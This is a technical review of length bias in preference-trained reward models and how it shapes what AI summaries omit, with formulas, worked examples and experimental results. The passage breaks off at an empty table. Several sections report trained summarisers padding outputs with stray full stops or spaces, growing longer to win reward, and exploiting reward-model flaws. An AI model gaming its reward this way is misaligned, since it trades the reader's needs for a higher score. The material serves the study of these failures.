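# Length bias in reward models and what AI summaries leave out

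## How summarisers are trained on preferences, and what counts as an omission

Automatic summarisation uses software to turn a long text into a shorter one that can be read in its place. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarise news articles, meetings and hospital records. Developers often train them on human preferences. People compare two outputs and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict those choices as a single score. The developers then train the summariser to score highly. The score tends to be higher for long outputs than their content warrants, which researchers call length bias. Developers counter it with length penalties and targets, and users ask for short answers, so the length of the finished summary depends on all of these influences. Anyone who reads only the summary misses whatever did not fit, which in a hospital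 record might be an allergy.

### From a Reddit post to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, described the whole pipeline for posts on the forum site Reddit, where writers often add their own short summary under the label TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). One of their examples is a post of about 165 words. A man of 20 has his first ever date tomorrow, although he had a girlfriend for three years. He met the girl at a festival a few days ago. They will cycle to the beach, the weather is not good enough for swimming, he is nervous, and he wants advice. Each of these is a claim, meaning a single checkable statement extracted from a text. Three summaries of the post keep different claims:

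| Claim in the post | Poster's own summary | Model trained to imitate such summaries | Model trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are going to the beach | yes | yes | yes |
| He wants to know what to bring and do | yes | yes | yes |
| He is nervous | yes | no | yes |
| He had a girlfriend for three years | yes | no | no |
| He met the girl a few days ago | no | yes | no |
| They will cycle there | no | no | yes |
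| The weather rules out swimming | no | no | no |

The last of the three runs to 28 words, which gives a compression ratio (source length divided by summary length) of about six.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers took a model already trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text, and trained it further to reproduce the posters' own summaries. The dataset had 123,169 posts, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. A known weakness of imitation is that the training objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from harmless ones, such as a different synonym.

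So the researchers collected judgements of quality instead. They sampled several summaries of each post, showed them to paid labellers in pairs and asked which was better. They released almost 65,000 of these comparisons. On a subset, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

The next step turns these choices into a number. A reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model, with an added output layer that gives one score to a summary *y* of a post *x*. The researchers fitted it with a loss that rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

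$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

*D* is the set of comparisons, *y*<sub>c</sub> is the summary the labeller chose and *y*<sub>r</sub> is the one the labeller rejected. The score is *r*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the labeller would choose *y*<sub>c</sub>, and 𝔼 takes the average over all comparisons. If the chosen summary scores one point higher, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training raises the chosen summary's score relative to the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it, as Lambert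 (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

All three summaries of the beach post leave out the weather, so comparing any two of them cannot show whether the weather mattered. A reward model can learn how much such a fact matters only from pairs in which one summary includes it and the other doesn't. The summary that includes it will usually also be longer, so the reward model may learn to favour length instead of the fact. The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues did favour longer summaries.

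In the last step a policy, which is the model in training and here the one that writes the summaries, learns to produce text with a high reward:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, π<sup>RL</sup> is the probability that the policy, with parameters φ, gives to the summary, and π<sup>SFT</sup> is the probability that the original supervised model gives to it. The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the supervised model. If the policy makes a summary ten times as probable as the supervised model did, the reward drops by about 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so the whole term is called the KL penalty.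 It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps the summaries close to the text on which the reward model was fitted. If the penalty is too weak, labellers rate the summaries worse as training continues, while the predicted preference stays high.

The reward arrives once, for the summary as a whole. Neither formula contains a term for length or for any particular fact.

Several methods can put these preferences to work:

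- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Stiennon and colleagues used, makes outputs more likely when they earn more than a second network predicted, and clips each update so that the policy cannot move far in one step.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that second network, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one.
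- Best-of-N selection leaves the model as it is, draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

Recent summarisers are often still trained with reinforcement learning, but the score comes from a different source. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) trains a summariser for dialogues with several speakers, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. Its reward has four parts: word overlap with a reference summary, similarity of meaning to it, length, and a score from a reward model that applies written principles. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summariser for the memory of AI agents. A second, frozen model tries to reconstruct hidden blocks of the agent's history, and an AI judge scores both how much of the reconstruction is right and how much of the original it recovers. The second measure directly penalises lost content, which a single preference score does not. Findings about human preferences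 may therefore apply only partly to such systems.

### Salience and coverage

Summaries are meant to leave out most of their source, so missing content is an omission only if it is salient, meaning that it deserves a place in the summary for a stated reader and purpose. Identifying an omission therefore requires judging both how salient a piece of content is and whether, or how fully, the summary covers it.

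Whether leaving out the sentence about the weather counts as an omission depends on what the reader needs the summary for. It is an omission for strangers who want to suggest what to bring, because if they read only the summary they will think of swimwear and towels. A moderator who only has to file the post under dating advice doesn't need the sentence, so cutting it is good editing. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a paper on mRNA vaccines. A biomedical researcher may need the methods and statistical results, while a family physician may be better served by patient guidance and contraindications (reasons a patient should not have the vaccine).

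Claim recall, the share of the claims a summary should include that it does include, also depends on the choice of reader. Suppose the strangers need four claims: the beach, the bicycles, the weather and the request for advice. The preference-trained summary then has a claim recall of three in four, and the other two have a recall of two in four. If the moderator needs only the beach and the request for advice, all three summaries have full recall. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who chose the list of claims and for which reader.

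People also disagree about what counts as an omission. In *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), two board-certified clinicians reviewed 250 sentences that a detector had flagged as missing from AI summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician judged 141 of them to be clinically meaningful omissions, but both did so for only 71. Neither had treated the patients, which may have increased their disagreement.

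A written standard seems to help graders agree on which details matter. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two AI models grade the importance of the same details in medical consultations. Agreement was 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric it was 0.66, although the second test also used a different pair of models and a different set of details. The annotation guidelines in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) also set a written standard, for summaries of clinical trial reports. They name a typical reader in the field, remind annotators that this reader will see only the summary, and ask them to rate questions the summary could answer on a scale from "exclude" to "definitely include".

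Coverage is easier to judge, but it has degrees. Lin and colleagues grade each sentence from the patient's notes as absent from the summary, directly stated in it, or indirectly reflected. An indirectly reflected sentence supports a statement in the summary but adds a value, a date or a method that the summary lacks. If a summary names a chronic lung disease but leaves out three days of worsening breathlessness, the sentence about breathlessness is indirectly reflected. When two clinicians graded 300 sentences, they agreed on 81%, and most of their disagreements were between "absent" and "indirectly reflected". A study that counts indirectly reflected sentences as covered will report fewer omissions than one that does not.

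### Why a missing fact is harder to check than a false one

The better-known failure of AI summaries is hallucination, a statement in the summary that the source does not support. If a summary of the beach post said the couple drove there, a checker could compare that sentence with the post and see that they went by bicycle. To notice that the summary omits the weather, the checker has to read the whole post, decide what matters in it and then look for each item in the summary. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a summary can pass a complete fact-check and still lack the decision, condition or quantity that the reader needed. Their method tests for one fact that somebody has picked out in advance, so it measures coverage but does not judge salience.

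Fox and colleagues found that AI judges that detect added or altered facts fairly well perform close to chance when a fact is missing. They also cite an experiment in which physicians caught both kinds of planted error at about the same rate, so the weakness may be specific to AI judges.

Fox and colleagues test whether facts from a consultation appear in the note. They call this a stricter standard than adequate clinical documentation, because a concise note can properly leave some facts out. The count of missing facts is therefore an upper limit on the number of omissions. How many of those facts count as omissions depends on the reader.

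### Three sources of brevity

A summary can be short because of how developers trained the model, because of the length someone requested or allowed, or because the model writes briefly by default. Any claim that brevity causes omissions needs to distinguish these causes, because each has a different remedy.

A length term is any part of the training reward that depends on length alone, whether a penalty, a bonus or a target. *SUMONE* penalises the summary's length, with a weight λ that sets how much information can be given up for compression. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes a job-search system whose developers used a length penalty to train a model to shorten job descriptions before a second model ranks them. The median description shrank by 93%, and the developers had set a 2% limit on lost ranking quality. That is a good trade for ranking,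 but a job-seeker can't tell from these figures which conditions of employment were removed.

A length budget is the maximum length that someone requests or allows for a summary, and it applies when the model writes the summary. If the prompt states the limit ("under 150 words"), the model can select content to fit. A hard cap on tokens cuts the text off at a set point, so anything that would have come after that point is missing.

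When nobody penalises length or sets a limit, a model writes at the length it learned in training, which is often long. Lambert compares answers to the same question from two versions of the open model Tülu 3. The version with preference training gives similar information at greater length and with more formatting, even though its developers used a form of DPO that controls for length. Training can also make summaries too short. When Stiennon and colleagues gave news articles to their Reddit-trained models, the summaries were about half as long as those from models trained on news. The models had kept to the short length they learned from Reddit, and the quality ratings suggested that longer summaries would have done better.

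In practice the three mix. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) uses GRPO to teach models to follow whatever length the user sets in the prompt. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) tries to separate the three, for a model that summarises its own reasoning partway through a problem. A version of the summariser trained only on a length penalty wrote summaries with a median of 139 tokens and hit the token cap 1.7% of the time, and accuracy on the problems was 48.1%. A version trained on the full reward, which included the penalty, wrote a median of 419 tokens, hit the cap 24.5% of the time and reached 59.3%. Staying within the budget was not enough to match that accuracy, but the two versions differ both in length and in what their training rewarded,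 so the gap of 11 points cannot be attributed to brevity alone.

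## Theory: what a length term in the reward does to a summary

A length term in the reward acts as a price on tokens. Suppose that a reward model scores a summary by adding up a separate value for each fact in it, and that developers subtract a fixed amount λ for every token:

$$R(S) = \sum_{i \in S} v_i - \lambda \sum_{i \in S} c_i = \sum_{i \in S} (v_i - \lambda c_i)$$

*S* is the set of facts in the summary, *v*<sub>i</sub> is the value the reward model assigns to fact *i*, and *c*<sub>i</sub> is the number of tokens needed to state it. Each fact adds its own term to the sum, so including fact *i* raises the reward only if *v*<sub>i</sub> exceeds λ*c*<sub>i</sub>.

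This example uses invented numbers for a summary of a hospital stay. Anticoagulants are drugs that slow blood clotting, and a patient who takes one at the wrong time may bleed.

| Content | Value to the reward model | Tokens | Value per token | Value minus cost at λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1.0 | 10 | 0.100 | +0.70 |
| Treatment | 0.8 | 12 | 0.067 | +0.44 |
| Follow-up date | 0.4 | 10 | 0.040 | +0.10 |
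| "Stop the anticoagulant until 14 March" | 0.3 | 12 | 0.025 | −0.06 |
| Courteous framing | 0.2 | 10 | 0.020 | −0.10 |

With no length penalty, the best summary includes all five items and runs to 54 tokens. A penalty of 0.03 per token shortens it to 32 tokens and removes the anticoagulant instruction as well as the courtesies. A penalty between 0.020 and 0.025 would have removed only the courtesies, as the developers wanted. As the penalty rises, the summary first loses the content that adds the least reward per token, which is not necessarily the content that matters least to the patient. Length-budget tests, covered later, measure what real models drop.

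A negative length penalty is a bonus for length. With a bonus of 0.03 per token, a useless 10-token sentence that the reward model scores at −0.1 gains 0.3 for its length, so the summary includes it. A reward model with length bias adds a bonus like this without anyone having chosen it. If the bias adds *b* per token, the effective penalty is λ − *b*, so setting λ to exactly *b* restores the five-item summary and excludes the useless sentence. A larger penalty starts to put facts at risk of being left out. Developers don't know *b* exactly, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can push the model towards another.

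A length penalty is most likely to remove facts that the reward model does not value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for a limited resource, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. If the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum, because any resources used on it could have gone to an attribute that is included. The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes, two of them in the objective. The person's total utility rises at first and then falls. A summariser could follow the same path, improving as it cuts padding and then getting worse once it starts cutting facts. One remedy is to increase the reward for facts rather than reduce the length penalty. *SUMONE* does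 this by rewarding recoverable content.

### Targets, caps and thresholds

The linear penalty is only one way to write a length term. In the table below, *L* is the length of the summary, *T* is a limit or target, and the penalty rate is 0.03 throughout. The summary can also include the useless sentence. "First three" means the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up date.

| Length term | Formula | *T* = 32 | *T* = 42 | *T* = 64 |
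|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | −λ*L* | First three | First three | First three |
| Deviation from a target | −λ\|*L* − *T*\| | First three | First three and the anticoagulant line | All five and the useless sentence |
| Penalty above a threshold | −λ max(0, *L* − *T*) | First three | First three and the anticoagulant line | All five |
| Hard cap | *L* ≤ *T* | First three | First three and the courtesies | All five |

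At 32 tokens, the form of the length term makes no difference. At 42, the hard cap leaves ten tokens after the first three facts, which is enough for the courtesies but not for the 12-token anticoagulant line, even though the line is worth more in total and per token. The two softer forms subtract only 0.06 for running two tokens over, so the summary includes the line. At 64, under the target, a summary with no useful content left to add still earns reward by padding.

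The hard cap makes the choice a knapsack problem, which means filling a limited space with the most valuable items. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this formulation for extractive summarisation, which copies whole sentences from the source. The software in *Large-Margin Learning of Submodular Summarization Methods* (2011) adds sentences one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the score most relative to its length. Both methods account for the limit when selecting sentences, but a plain cut-off does not. If a summary opens with the courtesies, then gives the diagnosis and treatment, a cut-off at 32 tokens removes both the follow-up date and the anticoagulant line.

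Real summarisers use target lengths. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces one because early models wrote up to five times the desired length. Its length reward is exp(−|*L* − *T*|/*T*), where *L* is the summary's length and *T* is the target. This gives 1 at the target, 0.61 at half of it and 0.37 at double. A second reward, with twice the emphasis, measures how well the summary's topics match those of the sources. But topics are a coarse measure of content, so a summary that mentions anticoagulation could score well on coverage even if it omits the date.

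Length penalties with a threshold are common in training models to reason. *DAPO* (2025) applies no penalty up to a set length, then one that grows with each further token up to a maximum. *ReToolSQL* (2026) uses the same form on a model that writes database queries, with a penalty that starts at 6,000 tokens and reaches 0.5 at 8,000. Each token in between therefore adds 0.00025 to the penalty, before the developers weight it against the rest of the reward. Below 6,000 tokens, the penalty gives the model no reason to cut a fact.

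Developers can also choose an average length and let training adjust the length penalty, λ, to meet it. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises λ when the latest batch of outputs averages longer than the budget and lowers it when the batch averages shorter. *Leash* (2025) also limits the average rather than every output, because a strict limit on each one is hard to enforce in training. An average budget suits summaries because a complicated record can use more tokens than average. But the penalty then depends on the whole batch, so whether a summary keeps the anticoagulant line depends partly on how long other patients' summaries are.

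A different approach multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, use

$$\hat R = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha L/\bar L}$$

where *L̄* is the average length of the outputs sampled for the same prompt and α sets the strength. A penalty that developers subtract rewards brevity even when the content is poor. Under multiplication a summary with no value gains nothing by being short. There is still a price, which works out at α*V*/(*L̄* + α*L*) per token for a summary of value *V*. Take the first three facts, with *V* = 2.2 and *L* = 32, and suppose that α is 1 and the average length is 44. The price is then 0.029, and the anticoagulant line, at 0.025, still goes.

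### Where real training departs from the arithmetic

The example makes four assumptions, none of which holds in practice: the values of the facts add up, each fact takes a fixed number of tokens, there is no KL penalty, and training finds the best summary exactly.

The values of different facts can overlap. If the treatment line already names the anticoagulant, a reward model may treat the instruction to stop it as partial repetition and value it at less than 0.3. The scoring function in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* accounts for this overlap by capping the credit for each concept. Facts can also depend on one another. For example, "until 14 March" is useless without the instruction it qualifies. According to the same work, weights on separate concepts may miss this dependence.

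The model can also keep a fact by stating it in fewer tokens. With a penalty of 0.03 per token, a fact that adds 0.3 to the reward stays if the model can state it in fewer than ten tokens. If the model shortens the anticoagulant line to seven tokens, the line adds a net 0.09. But the model may shorten it too far. Suppose that "Stop the anticoagulant" takes four tokens and the reward model scores it at 0.25. It adds a net 0.13, so this version scores higher even though it omits the date and leaves the patient with no instruction to restart.

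The KL penalty turns a cut into a change in probability. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the best possible policy when the reward includes both a KL penalty and a price on length. In the notation used here it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda |y|}{\beta}\right)$$

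where π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before preference training, |*y*| is the length of the summary and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two summaries that differ only in the anticoagulant line and that the original model finds equally likely. With β at 0.1, one of the settings that Park and colleagues tried, the trained model prefers the version with the line 95% of the time if length is free. At a price of 0.03 that falls to 35%. The instruction would appear in some patients' summaries and not in others, so a developer who reads a handful might never notice the problem. As β approaches zero, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the policy concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward, and the simple rule returns.

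Park and colleagues apply the same length penalty to DPO by adding a margin that depends on the difference in length between the two outputs in each pair. Pairs in which people chose the shorter output then have more influence on training.

The optimiser also affects summary length. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group, so the effective length penalty differs from the λ that developers set. If every summary in a group gets the same content score, only length separates them, and dividing by the spread cancels λ. A λ of 0.001 then pushes towards brevity as hard as a λ of 0.03. This follows from the formulas in Li, Lou and colleagues, and it matters for omissions because a reward model that barely lowers its score for a missing fact will produce groups close to this case. GRPO can also favour some lengths without a length term. *A First-Principles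 Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that standard GRPO averages the loss over each output's tokens, so a long bad output gets a smaller penalty per token than a short bad one.

Training may also fail to reach the best trade-off. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes reward collapse, in which length penalties under GRPO make both length and accuracy fall suddenly. On mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues compared a linear length penalty with one that applies only above a budget of 1,500 tokens. The linear penalty pushed the model towards extremely short answers and made training unstable, yet the final model averaged 3,281 tokens, against 2,119 with the other penalty. Liu and colleagues' guarantee of near-optimal results assumes that every training step finds an exact maximum, which doesn't happen in real training. Mathematics is an easier case than summarisation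 because software can check whether a short answer is still correct.

### Why no short summary can serve every question

Better values and better training would not remove one limit on all summaries. *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, argues that a summary that discards information can be identical for two different sources. Suppose that one patient must stop the anticoagulant until 14 March and another until 14 April, that their records otherwise match, and that both records yield the same 32-token summary, which omits the date. A reader who has only the summary, however capable, must give the same answer for both patients when asked whether they should be taking the drug on 20 March, and will be wrong about one. A longer summary can include the date, but unless it preserves everything, some other pair of records will still share a summary.

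Information theory puts numbers on the loss. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply a standard result, Fano's inequality, to any summary of at most *B* bits that is too small for the question:

$$P_e \ge \frac{H(Y\mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

*P*<sub>e</sub> is the probability of a wrong answer, *H*(*Y*|*Q*) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, once the question is known, and |𝒴| is the number of possible answers. If a question asks for ten independent yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 possible answers and ten bits of uncertainty. A four-bit summary must then lead to a wrong answer at least half the time.

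A writer who knows the question in advance can use the whole summary to answer it. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that a writer who doesn't know the question needs extra bits roughly equal to the uncertainty about which question will come, but this estimate is too low for independent facts. If a reader will ask about one of ten independent yes-or-no facts, a writer who knows which one needs one bit, and a writer who doesn't needs ten to be sure of answering correctly. The difference is nine bits, while the uncertainty about the question is only 3.3 bits.

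In *COSMIC*, Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024) proved lower and upper limits on the error in any later classification task based on the summaries, including tasks nobody anticipated. The limits depend on the mutual information between sources and summaries, which measures how much a summary reveals about its source. More mutual information lowers both limits. This supports using mutual information as a general measure of quality, but a single figure for a summariser cannot identify which fact is missing from a particular patient's summary.

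Summarising a summary makes the loss worse. Colaco and Lahjouji had a small language model read a long document with twelve facts spread through it, one piece at a time. When the model repeatedly replaced its notes with a new summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts at the end. When it instead kept the original pieces and looked up the relevant one for each question, recall stayed near 95%.

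### How large a summary has to be

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) worked out how much space a summary needs for a given set of questions in *Context Compaction Theory*. They studied compaction, in which an AI agent replaces its earlier working history with a shorter version that fits the model's input limit. They describe it as two games.

In the selection game, which describes extractive summaries, an adversary fixes a set of items, each with a size. The player keeps a subset that fits the budget, then sees a question and is scored on how well the subset answers it. In the generation game, which describes the free-form summaries of language models, the player may write any message within the budget, including words that don't appear in the source. The player must choose both the message and a method for answering questions from it before seeing the question.

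The guarantee depends on how the question arises. One version measures average error when the history and question are drawn together from a known distribution. The other requires low error for every possible history and question. A summary can do well on average and still fail on a rare combination, such as a question about a drug that few patients take.

Their main theorem shows that the generation game is equivalent to one-way communication, a well-studied problem in which Alice holds the source, Bob holds the question, and Alice may send Bob one message before he answers. The smallest budget that keeps error below a chosen level equals the length of the shortest message that lets Bob keep his error below that level. The proof is direct because the summariser does Alice's job and the reader does Bob's. Decades of results on one-way communication therefore apply to summaries.

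A generated message can be much shorter than a copied one. Tirmazi and colleagues consider a source that contains some of the *n* items in a catalogue, where the only question is which ones. A generated message can answer with *n* bits, one yes-or-no bit per catalogue entry. A method that copies items needs *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits in the worst case. For a catalogue of 1,024 items, the generated message takes 1,024 bits, while copying takes up to 10,240.

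Some questions leave little room for compression. The paper's example is an agent that has listed the software packages a project uses and must later say whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. Because the later list could contain any single package, a summary that is always right has to preserve the project's list exactly. The same is true of a patient's medicines if a safety notice arrives later. Identifying ten drugs out of 4,096 takes about 98 bits, compared with 120 for writing down ten 12-bit codes.

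These results cover information but not computation. A lower limit applies to every summariser, but even if an efficient message exists, a language model may not be able to write or read it. The theorem also covers only one round of compaction, and it doesn't apply if an adversary reads the summary before choosing the question.

Tirmazi and colleagues measured how far one commercial system was from the optimum. They gave a list of 15,000 web addresses to Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, and said in the prompt that later questions would ask only whether a given address was on the list. The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, or fewer than 2,000 characters, and mostly described the kinds of address on the list. Over three runs of 200 questions, the error rate was between 50.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. The error rate was 2% when the model could see the full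 list.

A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for recording which items belong to a set, would have gotten about a third of the questions wrong using the same space, and the theoretical minimum was about a quarter. So lack of space explains only part of the failure, and the rest came from how the model used the space it took. The test covers one service and one unusual task, and the researchers caution that other models or prompts may do better.

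## Training experiments: reward models that favour longer summaries

Training experiments give developers a rough estimate of the size of length bias, which they need in order to cancel it. The experiments also test whether favouring longer summaries is really a bias, since longer summaries often contain more information.

### The Reddit experiment

Stiennon and colleagues expected length to complicate their results, which was one reason they chose a range of 24 to 48 tokens. They defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. Training then pushed the policies towards the upper end of the range, because longer summaries won more comparisons.

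Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. For a 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the figure was about 70%. Summary length accounted for about a third of the larger policy's advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

The labellers slightly preferred longer summaries. When they compared two summaries from the same model, they chose the longer one 54% to 57% of the time. The larger reward model scored the longer one higher 54% to 60% of the time. Over a million training episodes, a slight preference like this can lead a policy to write longer summaries consistently.

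The labellers' instructions also favoured fuller summaries. The researchers listed six qualities of a good summary and told labellers to give more weight to those near the top. Representing the post well came first, and conciseness came fifth.

### How length control works

To estimate how much of a win rate comes from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons. It predicts which summary a labeller will choose from two inputs: the identity of the policies that wrote the summaries, and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. In symbols,

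$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(q_A - q_B + k \log\frac{L_A}{L_B}\right)$$

where *q* is a quality score for each policy, *L* is the length of a summary and the coefficient *k* measures how strongly length affects the choice. Suppose that two policies have equal quality, that *k* is 1, and that policy A writes summaries twice as long as policy B's. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69 and σ(0.69) is 0.67, so A wins 67% of the time on length alone. If *k* were 0.5, A would win 59% of the time.

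The length-controlled win rate is the win rate the formula gives when both lengths are equal, which makes the last term zero. When *k* is 1, this amounts to dividing the odds of winning by the length ratio. A policy that wins 65% of comparisons has odds of 1.86 to 1. If its summaries are 25% longer than its rival's, dividing by 1.25 gives odds of 1.49 to 1, or a win rate of 60%.

On this measure, the larger policy's win rate against the posters' summaries fell by about five points, to about 65%. The policy also beat the supervised model at every summary length the researchers examined.

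Length made more difference when Google researchers repeated the experiment. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used the same Reddit data to compare reward models trained on human choices with reward models trained on an AI model's choices. The supervised model's summaries averaged 132 characters. Training on human choices raised the average to 161, and training on AI choices raised it to 164, so the growth does not depend on human labellers. Human raters then compared each policy's outputs with the supervised model's:

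| Task and source of the reward | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human choices | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries, choices by a larger AI model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries, choices by an AI model of the policy's size | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries, direct scores from an AI model | 74% | 65% |
| Helpful dialogue, human choices | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, choices by a larger AI model | 63% | 61% |

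In the first two rows, a length increase of less than a quarter accounts for 12 points of the win rate, more than half of the margin over 50%. In dialogue, length accounts for two or three points. The policy that learned from direct scores used no reward model, but controlling for length still lowered its win rate by nine points.

Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect because it assumes the regression has learned the true relationship between length and preference. Even a perfect regression would not show why longer summaries win. If a summary is longer because it includes one more fact the reader needs, setting the lengths equal also removes credit for that fact.

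Stiennon and colleagues ran into this problem with news articles. Labellers gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7, against 5.54 for the highlights that the news site had published. The three sentences were also about 50% longer. Adjusting for length cut the gap from 0.69 to 0.14, which suggested that the labellers had mostly been rewarding length. The researchers then reread the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which the three sentences had won by at least three points, and found good reasons for the scores besides length. These 20 accounted for about 0.5 points of the gap. In 13 of them the highlights omitted a key point, often because the site had written them for people who had already seen the headline, and in 10 the highlights contained information that was not in the article.

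### Content or padding

A longer summary is better for its reader when the extra words add something the reader needs. In the beach example, the preference-trained summary is three words longer than the supervised model's. It mentions the bicycles, which helps strangers decide what he should bring, but it also ends with "Thanks!", which adds no useful information.

The ratings suggest that much of the extra length was useful, and that labellers preferred longer summaries partly for their content. Labellers scored summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and the preference-trained policies improved most on coverage. Labellers gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of the larger policy's summaries, compared with 20% of the supervised model's and 23% of the posters' own.

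Some labellers put coverage ahead of accuracy. In one post, a bride was anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother and about organising her bridal party. The longer of two summaries mentioned the dress and the party but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses. The shorter summary was accurate but said only that she might cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the longer summary and three chose the shorter.

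An experiment with edited summaries comes closest to separating length from quality. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then asked other labellers to choose between the two versions without knowing which was edited. When the edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 89% of the time, and people preferred it equally often. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time. (The paper's main text gives the reward model's figure as 63%.) The reward model undervalued improvements that shortened the summary, which is length bias in the strict sense.

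The researchers also tested the reward models on text that was plainly padding, and the larger model was not always better at rejecting it. When they compared a post's title with the same title repeated twice, the larger model scored the repeated version higher 42% of the time, and the smaller model 15% of the time. They also added "What should I do?" to posters' summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller model scored these padded summaries higher 66% of the time, and the larger model 26% of the time.

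Lee and colleagues noticed that their trained summarisers often padded the ends of summaries with unnecessary full stops or spaces, possibly because the reward model scored these endings highly. They removed these symbols before showing the summaries to raters. Their win rates therefore apply to the cleaned summaries, and the lengths they report for the rated summaries exclude at least some of the padding.

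Without a KL penalty to keep the policy near the supervised model, summaries can grow far longer than is useful. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained summarisers on the Reddit data with and without this penalty. The average length was 51 with the penalty and 220 without it (the paper does not state the units). The win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were 58% and 42% respectively. Removing the penalty also frees the policy to exploit other flaws in the reward model, so length may not be the only reason for the lower win rate.

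Shen and colleagues also measured length bias in dialogue. The correlation between reward and length ranged from 0.18 to 0.39, depending on which language model they built the reward model from. With an ordinary reward model, outputs kept getting longer throughout training.

### How much of the reward is length?

The most thorough experiments concern question answering and dialogue rather than summaries. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, with preferences based on users' upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues for which a language model was prompted to write both a good and a bad reply.

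To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers sorted outputs by length into bins 20 tokens wide. Within each bin they compared the average reward before and after training, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more outputs. The result is the gain that remains among outputs of similar length. For WebGPT, the total gain was 0.82 and the gain within bins was 0.02.

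For quality, Singhal and colleagues used a panel of AI judges designed to imitate human raters. They also trained models on a reward that ignored content entirely and depended only on length: 1 − |*L*/*T* − 1|, where *L* is the output's length and *T* is a target of 156, 250 or 120 tokens for the three datasets. As a further comparison, they drew eight outputs from the untrained starting model and kept the longest. All win rates in this table are against that starting model:

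| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
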